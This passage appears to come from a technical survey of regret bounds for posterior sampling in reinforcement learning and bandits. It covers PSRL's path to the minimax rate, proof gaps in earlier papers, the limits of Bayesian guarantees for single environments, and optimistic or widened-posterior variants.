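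Confidence sets then show that the errors shrink. After $n$ visits to a state–action pair, the observed frequencies of the next states differ from the true probabilities by a total of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The confidence set contains every MDP that is this close to the data at every pair. It depends only on the history, so $M_k$ and $M^*$ are equally likely to fall outside it. Osband and colleagues choose its width so that this probability is at most $1/K$ for each of them in every episode. An episode's regret is at most $H$, so these failures add at most $2H$ in total.

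When both MDPs are in the set, their transition probabilities are close to each other as well. Values are at most $H$, so $e_h$ is at most of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$. The factors $1/\sqrt n$ add up as in the proof for bandits, with $SA$ pairs in place of the arms and $HK$ steps in place of the rounds, so their sum is at most of order $\sqrt{SA \cdot HK}$. Writing $\lesssim$ for a bound that omits constants and logarithms, we get

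$$\mathrm{BR}_K \lesssim H\sqrt S \cdot \sqrt{SAHK} = S\sqrt{AH^3K}.$$

The learner updates its counts only between episodes, which adds a smaller term that grows only logarithmically with $K$.

The bound holds for every prior, but it is very loose for small problems. Regret can't exceed the number of steps, and with the constant that Osband and colleagues give, the bound for an MDP of RiverSwim's size falls below that number only after more than 16 million steps.

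### Where the bound loses two factors

The *minimax regret* is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over all MDPs in a given class. For MDPs whose transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, it is of order $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. The basic bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$, which is about 14 for 10 states and 20 steps.

The factor $\sqrt S$ comes from measuring the distance between whole transition distributions, although the proof needs only the error in the expected value of the next state. If the values $V_{h+1}$ were fixed before the data arrived, this would be the error in an average of $n$ numbers between 0 and $H$, which is of order $H/\sqrt n$. But $V_{h+1}^{M_k}$ comes from the same draw as the transition probabilities, so it might be high at exactly the states whose sampled probabilities are too high. The proof therefore allows for the worst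 possible list of values.

In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) compare the error for a fixed list of values with the error for the worst list when the next states are equally likely. With 100 next states and 400 visits, the average error is at most $0.025H$ for the fixed list and about $0.19H$ for the worst one.

The factor $\sqrt H$ comes from allowing an error proportional to $H$ at every step. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. The variances from individual transitions sum to at most this amount, so they cannot all be of order $H^2$. For instance, a transition to a worthless state can greatly reduce the expected reward, but later transitions cannot reduce it further. The typical standard deviation at each step is therefore of order $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$.

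### Independent Dirichlet priors

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, tackle the factor $\sqrt S$ for priors that give each state–action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. They fix a list of values between 0 and $H$ and look at the expected next value under a random Dirichlet draw. If the Dirichlet parameters add up to $n$, this expectation is no more spread out than a Gaussian with variance $H^2/n$. The number of states does not appear in the variance, so the bound becomes

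$$\mathrm{BR}_K \lesssim \sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

Osband and Van Roy's proof has a gap in the case they study, where all steps share the same transition probabilities. In that case, the sampled values depend on the sampled transitions. They replace the sampled values with the worst list of values and apply the result for fixed lists, but the worst list also depends on the sampled transitions, and its error grows with $\sqrt S$. The argument works if every step has its own independent transition probabilities, because the values from the next step onwards then do not depend on the current transition. Goo and Hong list the 2017 result without objection, and their theorem implies a smaller bound once $K$ is large enough.

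Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the factor $\sqrt H$ could also be removed, which would give the minimax rate $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. To test this, they ran PSRL on chains with $N$ states and episodes of $N$ steps, in which only the policy that always goes right has a positive expected reward. They compared it with UCRL2 and with a variant that adds independent Gaussian noise to each value estimate. If regret grows as $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ or $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, the number of episodes needed to learn should grow as $N^5$, $N^4$ or $N^3$, respectively.

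The results for UCRL2, the Gaussian variant and PSRL matched these three predictions almost exactly, for chains of up to 100 states and runs of up to ten million episodes. The chains are fixed environments chosen to be difficult, not draws from the prior, so the results support the conjecture but do not test Bayesian regret directly.

Osband and Van Roy also showed that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm that uses a confidence set of MDPs in the standard way. In 2017, an optimistic algorithm called UCBVI reached the minimax rate, but its guarantee does not carry over to PSRL through this result. UCBVI adds a bonus separately at each step, and Goo and Hong point out that the resulting values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP.

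### Surrogate environments and a repaired proof

Botao Hao and Tor Lattimore took a different approach in 2022, based on the information ratio. An MDP's transition probabilities are continuous, so learning them exactly would take infinitely many nats. As Dong and Van Roy had done for bandits, Hao and Lattimore divided the possible environments into cells and used the cell $\zeta$ that contains the true environment as the learning target. If two MDPs are in the same cell, the optimal policy for one loses at most $\epsilon$ in value when it is used in the other.

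The proof replaces each cell with a *surrogate environment*, which depends only on the cell and the history. The surrogate must satisfy two conditions:

- The optimal policy for the true MDP loses at most $\epsilon$ in value when we move it to the surrogate.
- PSRL's policy has no higher an expected value in the surrogate than it has on average over the MDPs in the cell.

The regret of an episode is then at most $\epsilon$ more than the corresponding regret in the surrogate. The learner can gain at most $\mathbb{H}(\zeta)$ of information about the surrogate, so the usual information-ratio argument applies.

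Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that Hao and Lattimore had not proved the second condition. Hao and Lattimore had used Dong and Van Roy's lemma about mixing two options, which applies to an average over finitely many items. But the average over a cell is an integral, because a cell contains infinitely many MDPs even when the states and actions are finite in number.

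Moradipari and colleagues repaired the proof by using each cell's average MDP, which has the posterior mean transition probabilities and rewards. The probability of a path through an MDP is a product of transition probabilities from different steps. If these probabilities are independent within the cell, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so PSRL's policy has the same expected value in the average MDP as in the cell. They also gave a simpler alternative of picking an MDP from the cell where the policy's expected value is no higher than the cell's average, since at least one such MDP always exists.

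Moradipari and colleagues corrected a second mistake, in the order of the proof's steps. Hao and Lattimore squared an inequality whose left side could be negative, which is not valid because, for example, $-3 \le 2$ but $9 > 4$. The repaired proof replaces the true regret with the surrogate regret before squaring. Moradipari and colleagues also gave counterexamples to part of Hao and Lattimore's proof for linear MDPs.

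For finite MDPs, the repaired bound is

$$\mathrm{BR}_K \lesssim \lambda H\sqrt{SAK} + T_0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the *value diameter*, which measures how much optimal values differ between states, averaged over the prior. It is at most $H+1$ and can be much smaller if the learner can get from any state to any other quickly. The bound needs more assumptions than the basic proof:

- The prior treats the steps of an episode as independent, and the rewards as independent of the transitions.
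- With unlimited data from PSRL, the learner could identify the true environment.
- Almost every optimal policy visits almost every state–action pair at every step.

The last assumption fails for ordinary optimal policies, which choose one action in each state and never take the others. It can hold if we restrict the learner to policies that always explore a little, such as ε-greedy ones, and if every transition can lead to every state. Regret is then relative to the best of these policies.

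The term $T_0$ covers the episodes before the posterior has settled. It does not grow with the number of episodes, but the proof gives no explicit value for it, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that it can dominate the bound in practice.

The bound also relies on Hao and Lattimore's estimate that the entropy of the cell is of order $SAH$, up to a logarithm. A direct grid over the transition probabilities would give order $S^2AH$, since each state-action pair has $S-1$ free probabilities. It is not obvious that the smaller number of cells suffices when the steps must also stay independent within each cell.

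### Bounding ratio and entropy separately

An information-ratio bound uses the product of the ratio and the entropy. Multiplying the largest possible ratio by the largest possible entropy gives a bound for every prior, but Goo and Hong show that this bound can be much too large, because the two maxima can come from different priors.

In their example, the first step leads to one of $A$ intermediate states at random. In each of these states, one action is correct and earns a reward of 1, and all others earn nothing. They compare two priors. Under the first, all states share the same correct action, which could be any of the $A$ actions. Under the second, the correct action in each state is either action 1 or action 2, independently of the other states. For $A = 100$, the values are:

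| | Information ratio | Entropy (nats) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct action shared by all states | 17.5 | 4.6 | 81 |
| A separate correct action in each state | 0.36 | 69.3 | 25 |
| Largest ratio with largest entropy | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,213 |

With a shared action, the learner has little to find out, but each failure rules out only one candidate. It has much more to find out when the actions are separate, but one attempt in a state is enough to learn what it needs to know there. Combining the two maxima makes the regret bound almost four times as large as either prior requires. This factor grows like $\sqrt{A/\log A}$ and is about 27 with 10,000 actions.

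The information-ratio theorem still holds for each prior. But a proof of the minimax rate for all priors has to consider each prior's ratio and entropy together, or use another method.

### The minimax rate for every prior

Goo and Hong returned to confidence sets in September 2026 and proved that PSRL reaches the minimax rate for every prior. If each step of an episode can have its own transition probabilities and rewards, then for every $K$

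$$\mathrm{BR}_K \lesssim \sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2.$$

The minimax rate in this setting is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, because there are $H$ times as many unknown probabilities as when all steps share them. The prior can make any unknowns depend on each other. In an online shop, for example, a customer's response to one product may be evidence about their response to every other product, and independent Dirichlet priors cannot represent that dependence.

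The hard part is still the transition error, in which the sampled probabilities multiply values from the same sample. Goo and Hong split it with an *empirical reference* $\hat p$, the observed frequencies of the next states. At the current state, action and step, write $P_k$ and $P^*$ for the sampled and true transition probabilities, and $V_k$ and $V^*$ for the optimal values at the next step in the two MDPs. Then

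$$(P_k - P^*)V_k = (P_k - \hat p)V_k + (\hat p - P^*)V^* + (\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*),$$

where each product is a sum over next states.

In the earlier example, the probability of reaching the good state is 0.7 in the sampled MDP and 0.5 in the true one. Suppose the observed frequency is 0.6, and the good state is worth 10 in the sampled MDP and 8 in the true one. The error of 2 then splits as follows:

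| Term | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $(P_k - \hat p)V_k$ | Sampled MDP and data, using the sampled values | $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ |
| $(\hat p - P^*)V^*$ | Data and true MDP, using the true values | $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ |
| $(\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*)$ | Data and true MDP, using the difference in values | $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ |

The second term is the easiest to bound. Given the true MDP, the optimal values $V^*$ are fixed, so $\hat p V^*$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers. Its error is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V^*)/n}$, with no factor of $\sqrt S$.

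The first term looks harder, because $P_k$ and $V_k$ come from the same draw. Goo and Hong handle it by testing each candidate MDP with its own optimal values. An MDP belongs to their confidence set only if its predicted average of those values is close to the observed average and it passes simpler tests of its rewards and individual transition probabilities.

The true MDP passes all these tests in every episode with probability at least $1 - 1/(4K)$. The set of MDPs that pass depends only on the history, so in each episode the sampled MDP passes with the same probability as the true one. The proof does not require showing that the tests work for all MDPs at once, which would bring back a dependence on the size of the model class.

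The third term still needs a bound that works for any list of values, because $V_k - V^*$ depends on both the data and the draw. This costs a factor of $\sqrt S$. Omitting constants and logarithms, the three terms together give

$$|(P_k - P^*)V_k| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_k) + \mathrm{Var}(V^*)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{S\,\mathrm{Var}(V_k - V^*)}{n}} + \frac{SH}{n},$$

where the variances are over the next state in the true MDP.

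### The variance argument

The factor $\sqrt S$ is harmless if the variance of $V_k - V^*$ becomes small as the learner improves. To prove this, Goo and Hong bound the total variance over an episode. Take any functions $v_1, \ldots, v_H$ with values between $-H$ and $H$, and set $v_{H+1} = 0$. The variance at step $h$ is the expected square of $v_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ minus the square of its expectation $P^*v_{h+1}$. Adding these variances over an episode and pairing each squared value with the next step's squared expectation gives

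$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{Var}(v_{h+1}) \le \mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H\big[v_h(s_h)^2 - (P^*v_{h+1})^2\big] \le 2H\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H \big|v_h(s_h) - P^*v_{h+1}\big|.$$

The last step uses $x^2 - y^2 \le 2H|x-y|$ for $x$ and $y$ between $-H$ and $H$. The total variance is therefore small if $v_h$ is close to the expected value of $v_{h+1}$ at every step $h$.

For the true optimal values $V^*$, the difference at each step is the expected reward plus the amount by which the learner's action falls short of the best one. The rewards add up to at most $H$ and the shortfalls add up to $\Delta_k$ in expectation, so the total variance is at most $2H^2 + 2H\Delta_k$. The bound for $V_k$ is similar, with the transition errors in place of $\Delta_k$. These bounds already remove the extra factor of $\sqrt H$ from the basic proof, since the total variance per episode is of order $H^2$ instead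 of $H^3$.

For $V_k - V^*$, the two rewards nearly cancel, leaving the reward error, the transition error and the shortfall of the action at each step. The total variance is at most $2H$ times the sum of these errors and the episode's regret. It has no separate $H^2$ term, so it tends to zero as the errors and the regret do. Bounding it more crudely, by twice the sum of the separate variances of $V_k$ and $V^*$, would leave a term of order $H^2$ in every episode. Multiplying that term by $S$ would put the lost factor back into the main term of the bound.

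Now let $W$ be the expected total of the transition errors over all episodes. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is of order $SAH$, up to a logarithm, because each step has its own $SA$ state–action pairs. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each part of the error bound gives, apart from smaller terms,

$$W \lesssim \sqrt{SAH^3K} + \sqrt{S^2AH^2\,W} + S^2AH^2.$$

The unknown $W$ is on both sides, but on the right it is under a square root. Since $\sqrt{xy} \le (x+y)/2$, we can bound the middle term by a fraction of $W$ plus a multiple of $S^2AH^2$. Moving the fraction of $W$ to the left gives the theorem.

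The lower-order term $S^2AH^2$ comes from the errors of size $SH/n$ and from the third part of the split. It grows with $K$ only through logarithms, but with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it exceeds the main term for the first 80,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the first 8,000 episodes, the whole bound is weaker than the trivial bound of $HK$. With 100 states, the lower-order term exceeds the main term for about 80 million episodes. Goo and Hong leave open whether a better proof can remove it.

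When all steps share the same transition probabilities and rewards, they get a main term of $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ and a lower-order term of $SAH(S+H)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this proves the rate that Osband and Van Roy conjectured, up to the lower-order term, and it does so for every prior. The results so far compare as follows:

| Proof | Allowed prior | Main term | Factor above the minimax rate |
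|---|---|---|---|
| Basic proof, 2013 | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Gaussian comparison, 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
| Surrogate environments, 2023 | Independent steps, with further assumptions | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}$ | Up to $\sqrt H$ |
| Empirical reference with separate steps, 2026 | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | None |
| Empirical reference with shared steps, 2026 | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | None |

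The first two rows are for shared steps and the third is for separate ones. Modified forms of PSRL that add optimism to the samples had already reached the minimax rate. Goo and Hong's theorem covers the original algorithm, which uses one ordinary draw per episode.

### Larger state spaces

None of these bounds is useful if the number of states is very large. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014), Osband and Van Roy bounded PSRL's regret using the eluder dimension instead. Goo and Hong also extend their own proof to *linear-mixture* MDPs, in which the transition probabilities at each step are linear in $d$ unknown parameters. If the rewards are known, the regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for every prior, which is again the minimax rate. The best earlier bound was larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and required the parameters of different steps to be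 independent.

*Gaussian processes* are a common model for continuous control problems such as moving a robot arm. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Goo and Hong cite a 2026 paper by Flynn, Watson, Posner and Peters that proves sublinear regret bounds for PSRL with these models, even when the state space is unbounded.

### Exact samples, exact plans and resets

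Goo and Hong's theorem assumes that the learner can sample exactly from the posterior. This is easy with independent Dirichlet priors, where the learner only needs to keep counts, but often hard with the correlated priors that the theorem newly covers. Osband and colleagues suggest approximate methods such as Metropolis–Hastings, which draws samples through a long series of small random changes, but the theorem does not account for how approximation errors affect regret.

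The learner must also find the exact optimal policy for each sampled MDP. Dynamic programming does this quickly for a few hundred states, but not when the states are images. Moradipari and colleagues call the need for an optimal planner an important limitation in experiments.

Finally, every episode starts from $s_1$, so a bad action loses at most $H$. The proofs use this limit whenever a confidence set fails. Without resets, one bad action could lower the learner's reward forever. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adapts PSRL to a single unbroken run, but only for MDPs in which no action permanently reduces the best long-run average reward the learner can still achieve.

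## What a Bayesian regret bound says about a single environment

Goo and Hong's theorem bounds PSRL's regret on average over the prior, but a learner faces only one environment. The limit this places on regret in that environment depends on the environment's prior probability.

### Dividing by the prior probability

Suppose environment $\theta_0$ has prior probability $p$. Expected regret is never negative, so dropping all the other environments from the average can only lower it:

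$$\mathrm{BR}_T = \sum_\theta \rho(\theta)\,\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\theta) \ge p\,\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\theta_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\theta_0) \le \frac{\mathrm{BR}_T}{p}.$$

Take ten arms, each equally likely to be the best, and 100 equally likely environments, so that $p = 0.01$. Over 10,000 rounds, the information-ratio bound on Bayesian regret is 339. Dividing by $p$ gives a bound of 33,900 for any single environment, but regret cannot exceed 10,000 over that many rounds. The single-environment bound grows like $\sqrt T$, so it falls below $T$ after $11.5/p^2$ rounds, which is about 115,000 here and 11.5 million when $p = 0.001$.

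The argument also works for groups of environments. If arm 3 is best in ten of the 100 environments, the average regret over those ten is at most $339/0.1 = 3{,}390$. Markov's inequality doesn't require naming a group. It implies that the environments in which regret exceeds 3,390 have a total prior probability of at most 0.1. A Bayesian bound therefore limits regret substantially over most of the prior, but very little in any one rare environment.

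For Thompson sampling, the bound obtained by dividing by $p$ can be within a factor of two of the actual regret. In the earlier example of two arms with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose case 2 has a prior probability of 0.01. By probability matching, after any history, the probability that case 2 is true and the learner acts on case 1 equals the probability that case 1 is true and the learner acts on case 2. Each case therefore contributes half of the Bayesian regret, and the regret in case 2 is $\mathrm{BR}_T/(2p)$. Over an unlimited horizon, the Bayesian regret is 0.28, the regret in case 1 is 0.14 and the regret in case 2 is 13.8, about 99 times as much as in case 1.

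With a continuous prior, every environment has probability zero, so the conversion fails. We can try averaging over a small neighbourhood instead. Suppose the success probabilities of $K$ arms have independent uniform priors, and let $\theta_0$ be an environment where they are all near 1/2. The environments within $\epsilon$ of $\theta_0$ in every coordinate have prior probability $(2\epsilon)^K$, so their average regret is at most $\mathrm{BR}_T/(2\epsilon)^K$. By Pinsker's inequality, applied to the whole history, the regret in $\theta_0$ differs from this average by at most about $(2\epsilon + \epsilon\sqrt T)\,T$.

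To keep that difference well below $T$, $\epsilon$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. The neighbourhood's probability then shrinks like $T^{-K/2}$, and the converted bound grows like $T^{(K+1)/2}$, which is faster than $T$ for two or more arms. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the converted bound is about 21 million. A guarantee for a fixed environment under a continuous prior therefore requires a separate proof.

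### Three kinds of guarantee

*Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (Zhang and Combes, 2024) lists instance-dependent bounds as a third kind, alongside Bayesian and worst-case bounds. An instance-dependent bound is a formula that uses features of the specific environment, usually the gaps between the best arm's mean reward and those of the other arms.

| Guarantee | Averages over | Assumes | Permits us to conclude | Leaves open |
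|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Environments, rewards and the learner's random draws | The environment comes from the learner's prior | Average regret over the prior is small | Linear regret in environments with little prior probability |
| Worst-case frequentist | Rewards and the learner's random draws | The environment belongs to a known class | The same limit holds in every environment | How much lower regret is in easy environments |
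| Instance-dependent frequentist | Rewards and the learner's random draws | The environment belongs to the class and its gaps are positive | Regret grows slowly here, often like $\log T$ | Useful limits when the gaps are tiny |

All three bounds average over the rewards, so none of them limits the regret in a single run. Many papers therefore prove high-probability versions, which limit regret in all but a small fraction $\delta$ of runs.

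### Independent arms

Thompson sampling has good guarantees in every fixed environment with $K$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1. Agrawal and Goyal first proved a logarithmic bound, and in 2013 they proved a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Russo and Van Roy describe the 2013 bound as the first for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the gaps.

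The optimality result of Kaufmann and colleagues is instance-dependent. It means that for large $T$

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \approx \log T \sum_{a:\,\mu_a < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_a}{D(\mu_a \,\|\, \mu^*)},$$

where $D(\mu_a\|\mu^*)$ is the divergence between 0–1 rewards with those means. For success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is $0.2/0.0811 = 2.47$, so the leading term is about 23 after 10,000 rounds and 34 after a million. A learner that knows the two probabilities but not their order has a regret of only 3.4, however long it plays.

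These proofs do not assume that the environment is drawn from the prior, but they do require the learner to use a particular prior, typically an independent uniform one for each arm. Under such a prior, an arm the learner has not yet tried has a reasonable chance of getting a high sampled value. This can fail when arms share parameters or when one action combines many unknowns.

### Linear rewards and the widened posterior

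In linear bandits with $d$ features, optimistic algorithms match Thompson sampling's Bayesian rate of $d\sqrt T$ in every environment, up to logarithmic factors. The known worst-case bound for Thompson sampling is $d\sqrt{dT}$ and applies only to a modified version that multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by about $\sqrt d$.

*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) explains where the extra factor comes from. Frequentist proofs need the sampled parameter to be *optimistic* reasonably often, meaning that the expected reward it predicts for its own best action is at least the true expected reward of the true best action. If the estimate $\hat\theta$ underestimates the reward of the true best action, the random draw has to make up the difference in that action's direction.

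In units of the posterior's standard deviation, the estimation error typically has length $\sqrt d$. The random draw also has length about $\sqrt d$, but its direction is random, so its component along any given direction is only about 1. If the best action lines up with the error, the draw's component in that direction is too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and widening the posterior by that factor corrects this. When the prior and the noise model are correct, the error also points in a random direction, and no widening is necessary.

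Hamidi and Bayati proved that the widening is sometimes unavoidable. In one of their examples there are $3d$ parameters and three actions:

- Action 0 always has a mean reward of 0.
- Action $A'$ has a mean reward of $-\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$ times the sum of the first $d$ parameters.
- Action $A$ has the same mean reward as $A'$, plus $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$ times the sum of the other $2d$ parameters.

The learner assumes that the parameters are independent standard Gaussians and that the noise has variance 1. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and every parameter is actually 0.15. Then the mean reward is $-15$ for $A'$ and $+15$ for $A$. In the first round, the learner picks $A'$ with probability 1/4 and receives a reward of about $-15$. It concludes that the first $d$ parameters are larger than expected, which would lower the reward of $A$ by the same amount, so it reduces its estimates for both actions to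 about $-7.5$.

Action 0 now looks best, and taking it reveals nothing. The estimate for $A$ has a standard deviation of 1.58, so a posterior draw makes $A$ look better than 0 only about once in a million rounds. Until then the learner loses 15 per round. In general, regret grows linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in $d$.

This doesn't contradict the Bayesian bound. Under the learner's prior, the probability that $A'$ has a mean of $-15$ or less is about $4\times10^{-51}$, so failure in such environments adds almost nothing to the average regret.

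The learner can also fail when rewards are less noisy than it assumes. In another of Hamidi and Bayati's examples, it sees each of two parameters once and then takes a second look at whichever one it sampled higher. Because it assumes noisy rewards, the first look moves each estimate only halfway to the observed value. The second look raises its estimate of the chosen parameter, which tends to be the larger one, and nothing corrects the other estimate. If the rewards really have the assumed noise, this bias cancels, because upward noise in the first look also makes a parameter more likely to get the second. Without noise, the bias remains, and over many such pairs it adds up until the learner rejects a good action for an exponentially long time.

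Less widening can be enough if the best action varies from round to round and the posterior is about equally uncertain in all directions. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 new actions per round, Hamidi and Bayati widened the posterior by a factor of 5 when its uncertainty was about equal in all directions, and by the full amount otherwise. This version performed much closer to ordinary Thompson sampling than to the fully widened version.

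### Exponential delays in combinatorial problems

The failure in linear bandits required a wrong prior or noise model, but Zhang and Combes (2021), in *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*, found a failure with the correct reward distribution and an ordinary uniform prior.

A traveller chooses between two routes, each with $m$ road segments. Each segment is independently clear or blocked. The reward is the number of clear segments on the chosen route, and the traveller sees the state of every segment on that route. On route 1 every segment is always clear, while on route 2 each is clear with probability $1 - \Delta/m$, so the average rewards are $m$ and $m - \Delta$.

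Suppose the traveller starts with route 2 and soon learns that its reward is about $m - \Delta$. The segments of route 1 still have uniform priors, so a posterior draw for that route is a sum of $m$ independent uniform numbers, with mean $m/2$. For $\Delta \le 1$, the chance that this sum exceeds $m - \Delta$ is $\Delta^m/m!$. With $\Delta = 1$, that is one in 3.6 million for ten segments and about one in $2\times10^{18}$ for 20.

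A uniform prior on each segment implies near certainty that a long route is about half clear, even though the prior looks uninformative. Thompson sampling acts on that belief and rarely tests it. Zhang and Combes also point out that regret varies greatly between runs. A traveller who happens to start with route 1 may lose almost nothing.

The worst gap $\Delta$ depends on the horizon $T$. If $\Delta$ is set so that the traveller expects about one draw in favour of route 1 during $T$ rounds, it is proportional to $T^{-1/m}$. The worst-case regret is then at least of order $T^{1-1/m}$, which is almost linear when $m$ is large. For $T$ up to $2^m m!$, the worst-case regret is linear. Optimistic algorithms have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ on the same problem.

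Forcing the traveller to try both routes a fixed number of times doesn't solve this. After eight clear trips on route 1, the posterior mean for each of its segments is 0.9, which is still too low if route 2's segments are clear 99% of the time. For any fixed number of forced trips, the exponential delay returns if the gap is small enough.

Zhang and Combes (2024) removed the exponential term by using a wrong model, which treats the 0–1 outcomes as Gaussian. Their learner tries every item at least once and draws each item's value from a Gaussian centred on its observed average. After one trip on route 1, every segment of that route has an average of 1, with no prior to pull it back towards 1/2, and the learner picks that route at least half the time from then on. A learner that uses the correct reward distribution can do exponentially worse than one that ignores it, which they call the *mismatched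 sampling paradox*.

For general problems, their proof also requires a wider Gaussian. When actions contain up to ten items, its variance after 10,000 rounds is still about 18 times that of the ordinary Gaussian posterior. The resulting regret is at most logarithmic in $T$, apart from a smaller $\log\log T$ term and a term polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Rewarding hypotheses for being optimistic

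Widening the posterior adds randomness in every direction. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead gives extra weight to hypotheses that promise high rewards. In each round, the weight of hypothesis $\theta$ is multiplied by

$$\exp\Big(-\eta\,\big(f_\theta(A_t) - R_t\big)^2 + \lambda\min\big(b,\ \max_a f_\theta(a)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_\theta(a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ under $\theta$. The first term penalises prediction errors. The second rewards $\theta$ for the value of its best action, up to a limit $b$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives standard Thompson sampling with a Gaussian likelihood.

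The earlier example with one known arm shows the effect. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 1/2, and arm 2 with probability 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the true value for arm 2 is 3/4, but the prior gives that case a probability of one in a million. Standard Thompson sampling then takes a million rounds on average to first try arm 2, so its expected regret over a million rounds is at least 158,000, out of a possible 250,000.

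The highest mean reward is 3/4 in the better case and 1/2 in the worse one, so the feel-good term multiplies the odds of the better case by $e^{\lambda/4}$ per round, even while the learner pulls arm 1. The two cases become equally likely after about $55/\lambda$ rounds.

The bonus adds regret when arm 2 is the worse arm, because it keeps favouring the false hypothesis and only pulls of arm 2 produce evidence against that hypothesis. Each such pull lowers the log-odds by $\eta/4$ on average, so the learner has to pull arm 2 in about a fraction $\lambda/\eta$ of all rounds. Over $T$ rounds this adds $\lambda T/(4\eta)$ to the regret. With $\eta = 1$ and a million rounds, $\lambda = 0.0074$ makes the two sources of regret equal, at roughly 1,900 each. The learner therefore needs to know the horizon or lower $\lambda$ over time.

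### Optimistic versions of PSRL

Most frequentist results for Markov decision processes rely on drawing several samples and using the most favourable. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, studied a single unbroken run in an MDP of *diameter* $D$, the longest expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another. Their algorithm draws about $S$ transition distributions for each state–action pair from a widened posterior, and the planner chooses among them. They announced a worst-case regret bound of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps, which would have beaten the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

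That bound was wrong. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) showed that two of the lemmas behind it are false. According to one of them, the error in the expected value of the next state is at most about $D/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, for every list of state values between 0 and $D$ at once.

This fails, for example, when the next state is uniform over a huge number of states. If we assign the value $D$ to the states seen so far and 0 to the rest, the observed average is $D$, but the true expected value is almost 0, however large $n$ is. The same dependence on the worst list of values adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the basic PSRL proof.

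The corrected version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022), has a bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same as UCRL2's. Posterior sampling's remaining advantage is computational, because any standard planner can solve the sampled MDP, whereas UCRL2 has to search over a continuous range of transition probabilities.

For MDPs with episodes, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, reached the minimax rate. With $K$ episodes, and separate transition probabilities for each step, their regret bound is

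$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3,$$

up to constants and logarithms. It holds with high probability in every environment. The main term equals the one in Goo and Hong's Bayesian bound for ordinary PSRL.

Their algorithm widens the posterior by dividing the observed counts by a factor that grows logarithmically with $K$. It also starts each state–action pair with some imaginary transitions to a state that gives more reward than any real one. Each draw is then optimistic with probability at least about 0.08, so only logarithmically many draws are needed to make it very likely that at least one is optimistic. The constants are still large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires 237 draws per state–action pair at each step, while ordinary PSRL needs one.

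Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, do not model transitions. Their learner keeps a Gaussian distribution for the value of each action in each state and samples from it. The worst-case bound is larger than the minimax rate by a factor of $H$, the number of steps per episode. For the proof, they set the variance at $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits. With 20 steps, the standard deviation starts at about 716, although no value can exceed 20, and takes about 1,280 visits to fall to 20. Their experiments use a simpler version of the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

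### Fractional posteriors

Widening the posterior is usually a technical device in proofs. Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) give it a Bayesian interpretation in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*. A *fractional posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as a fraction of one. If the prior variance of a Gaussian process is also multiplied by $1/\alpha$, the posterior mean stays the same and the posterior variance grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

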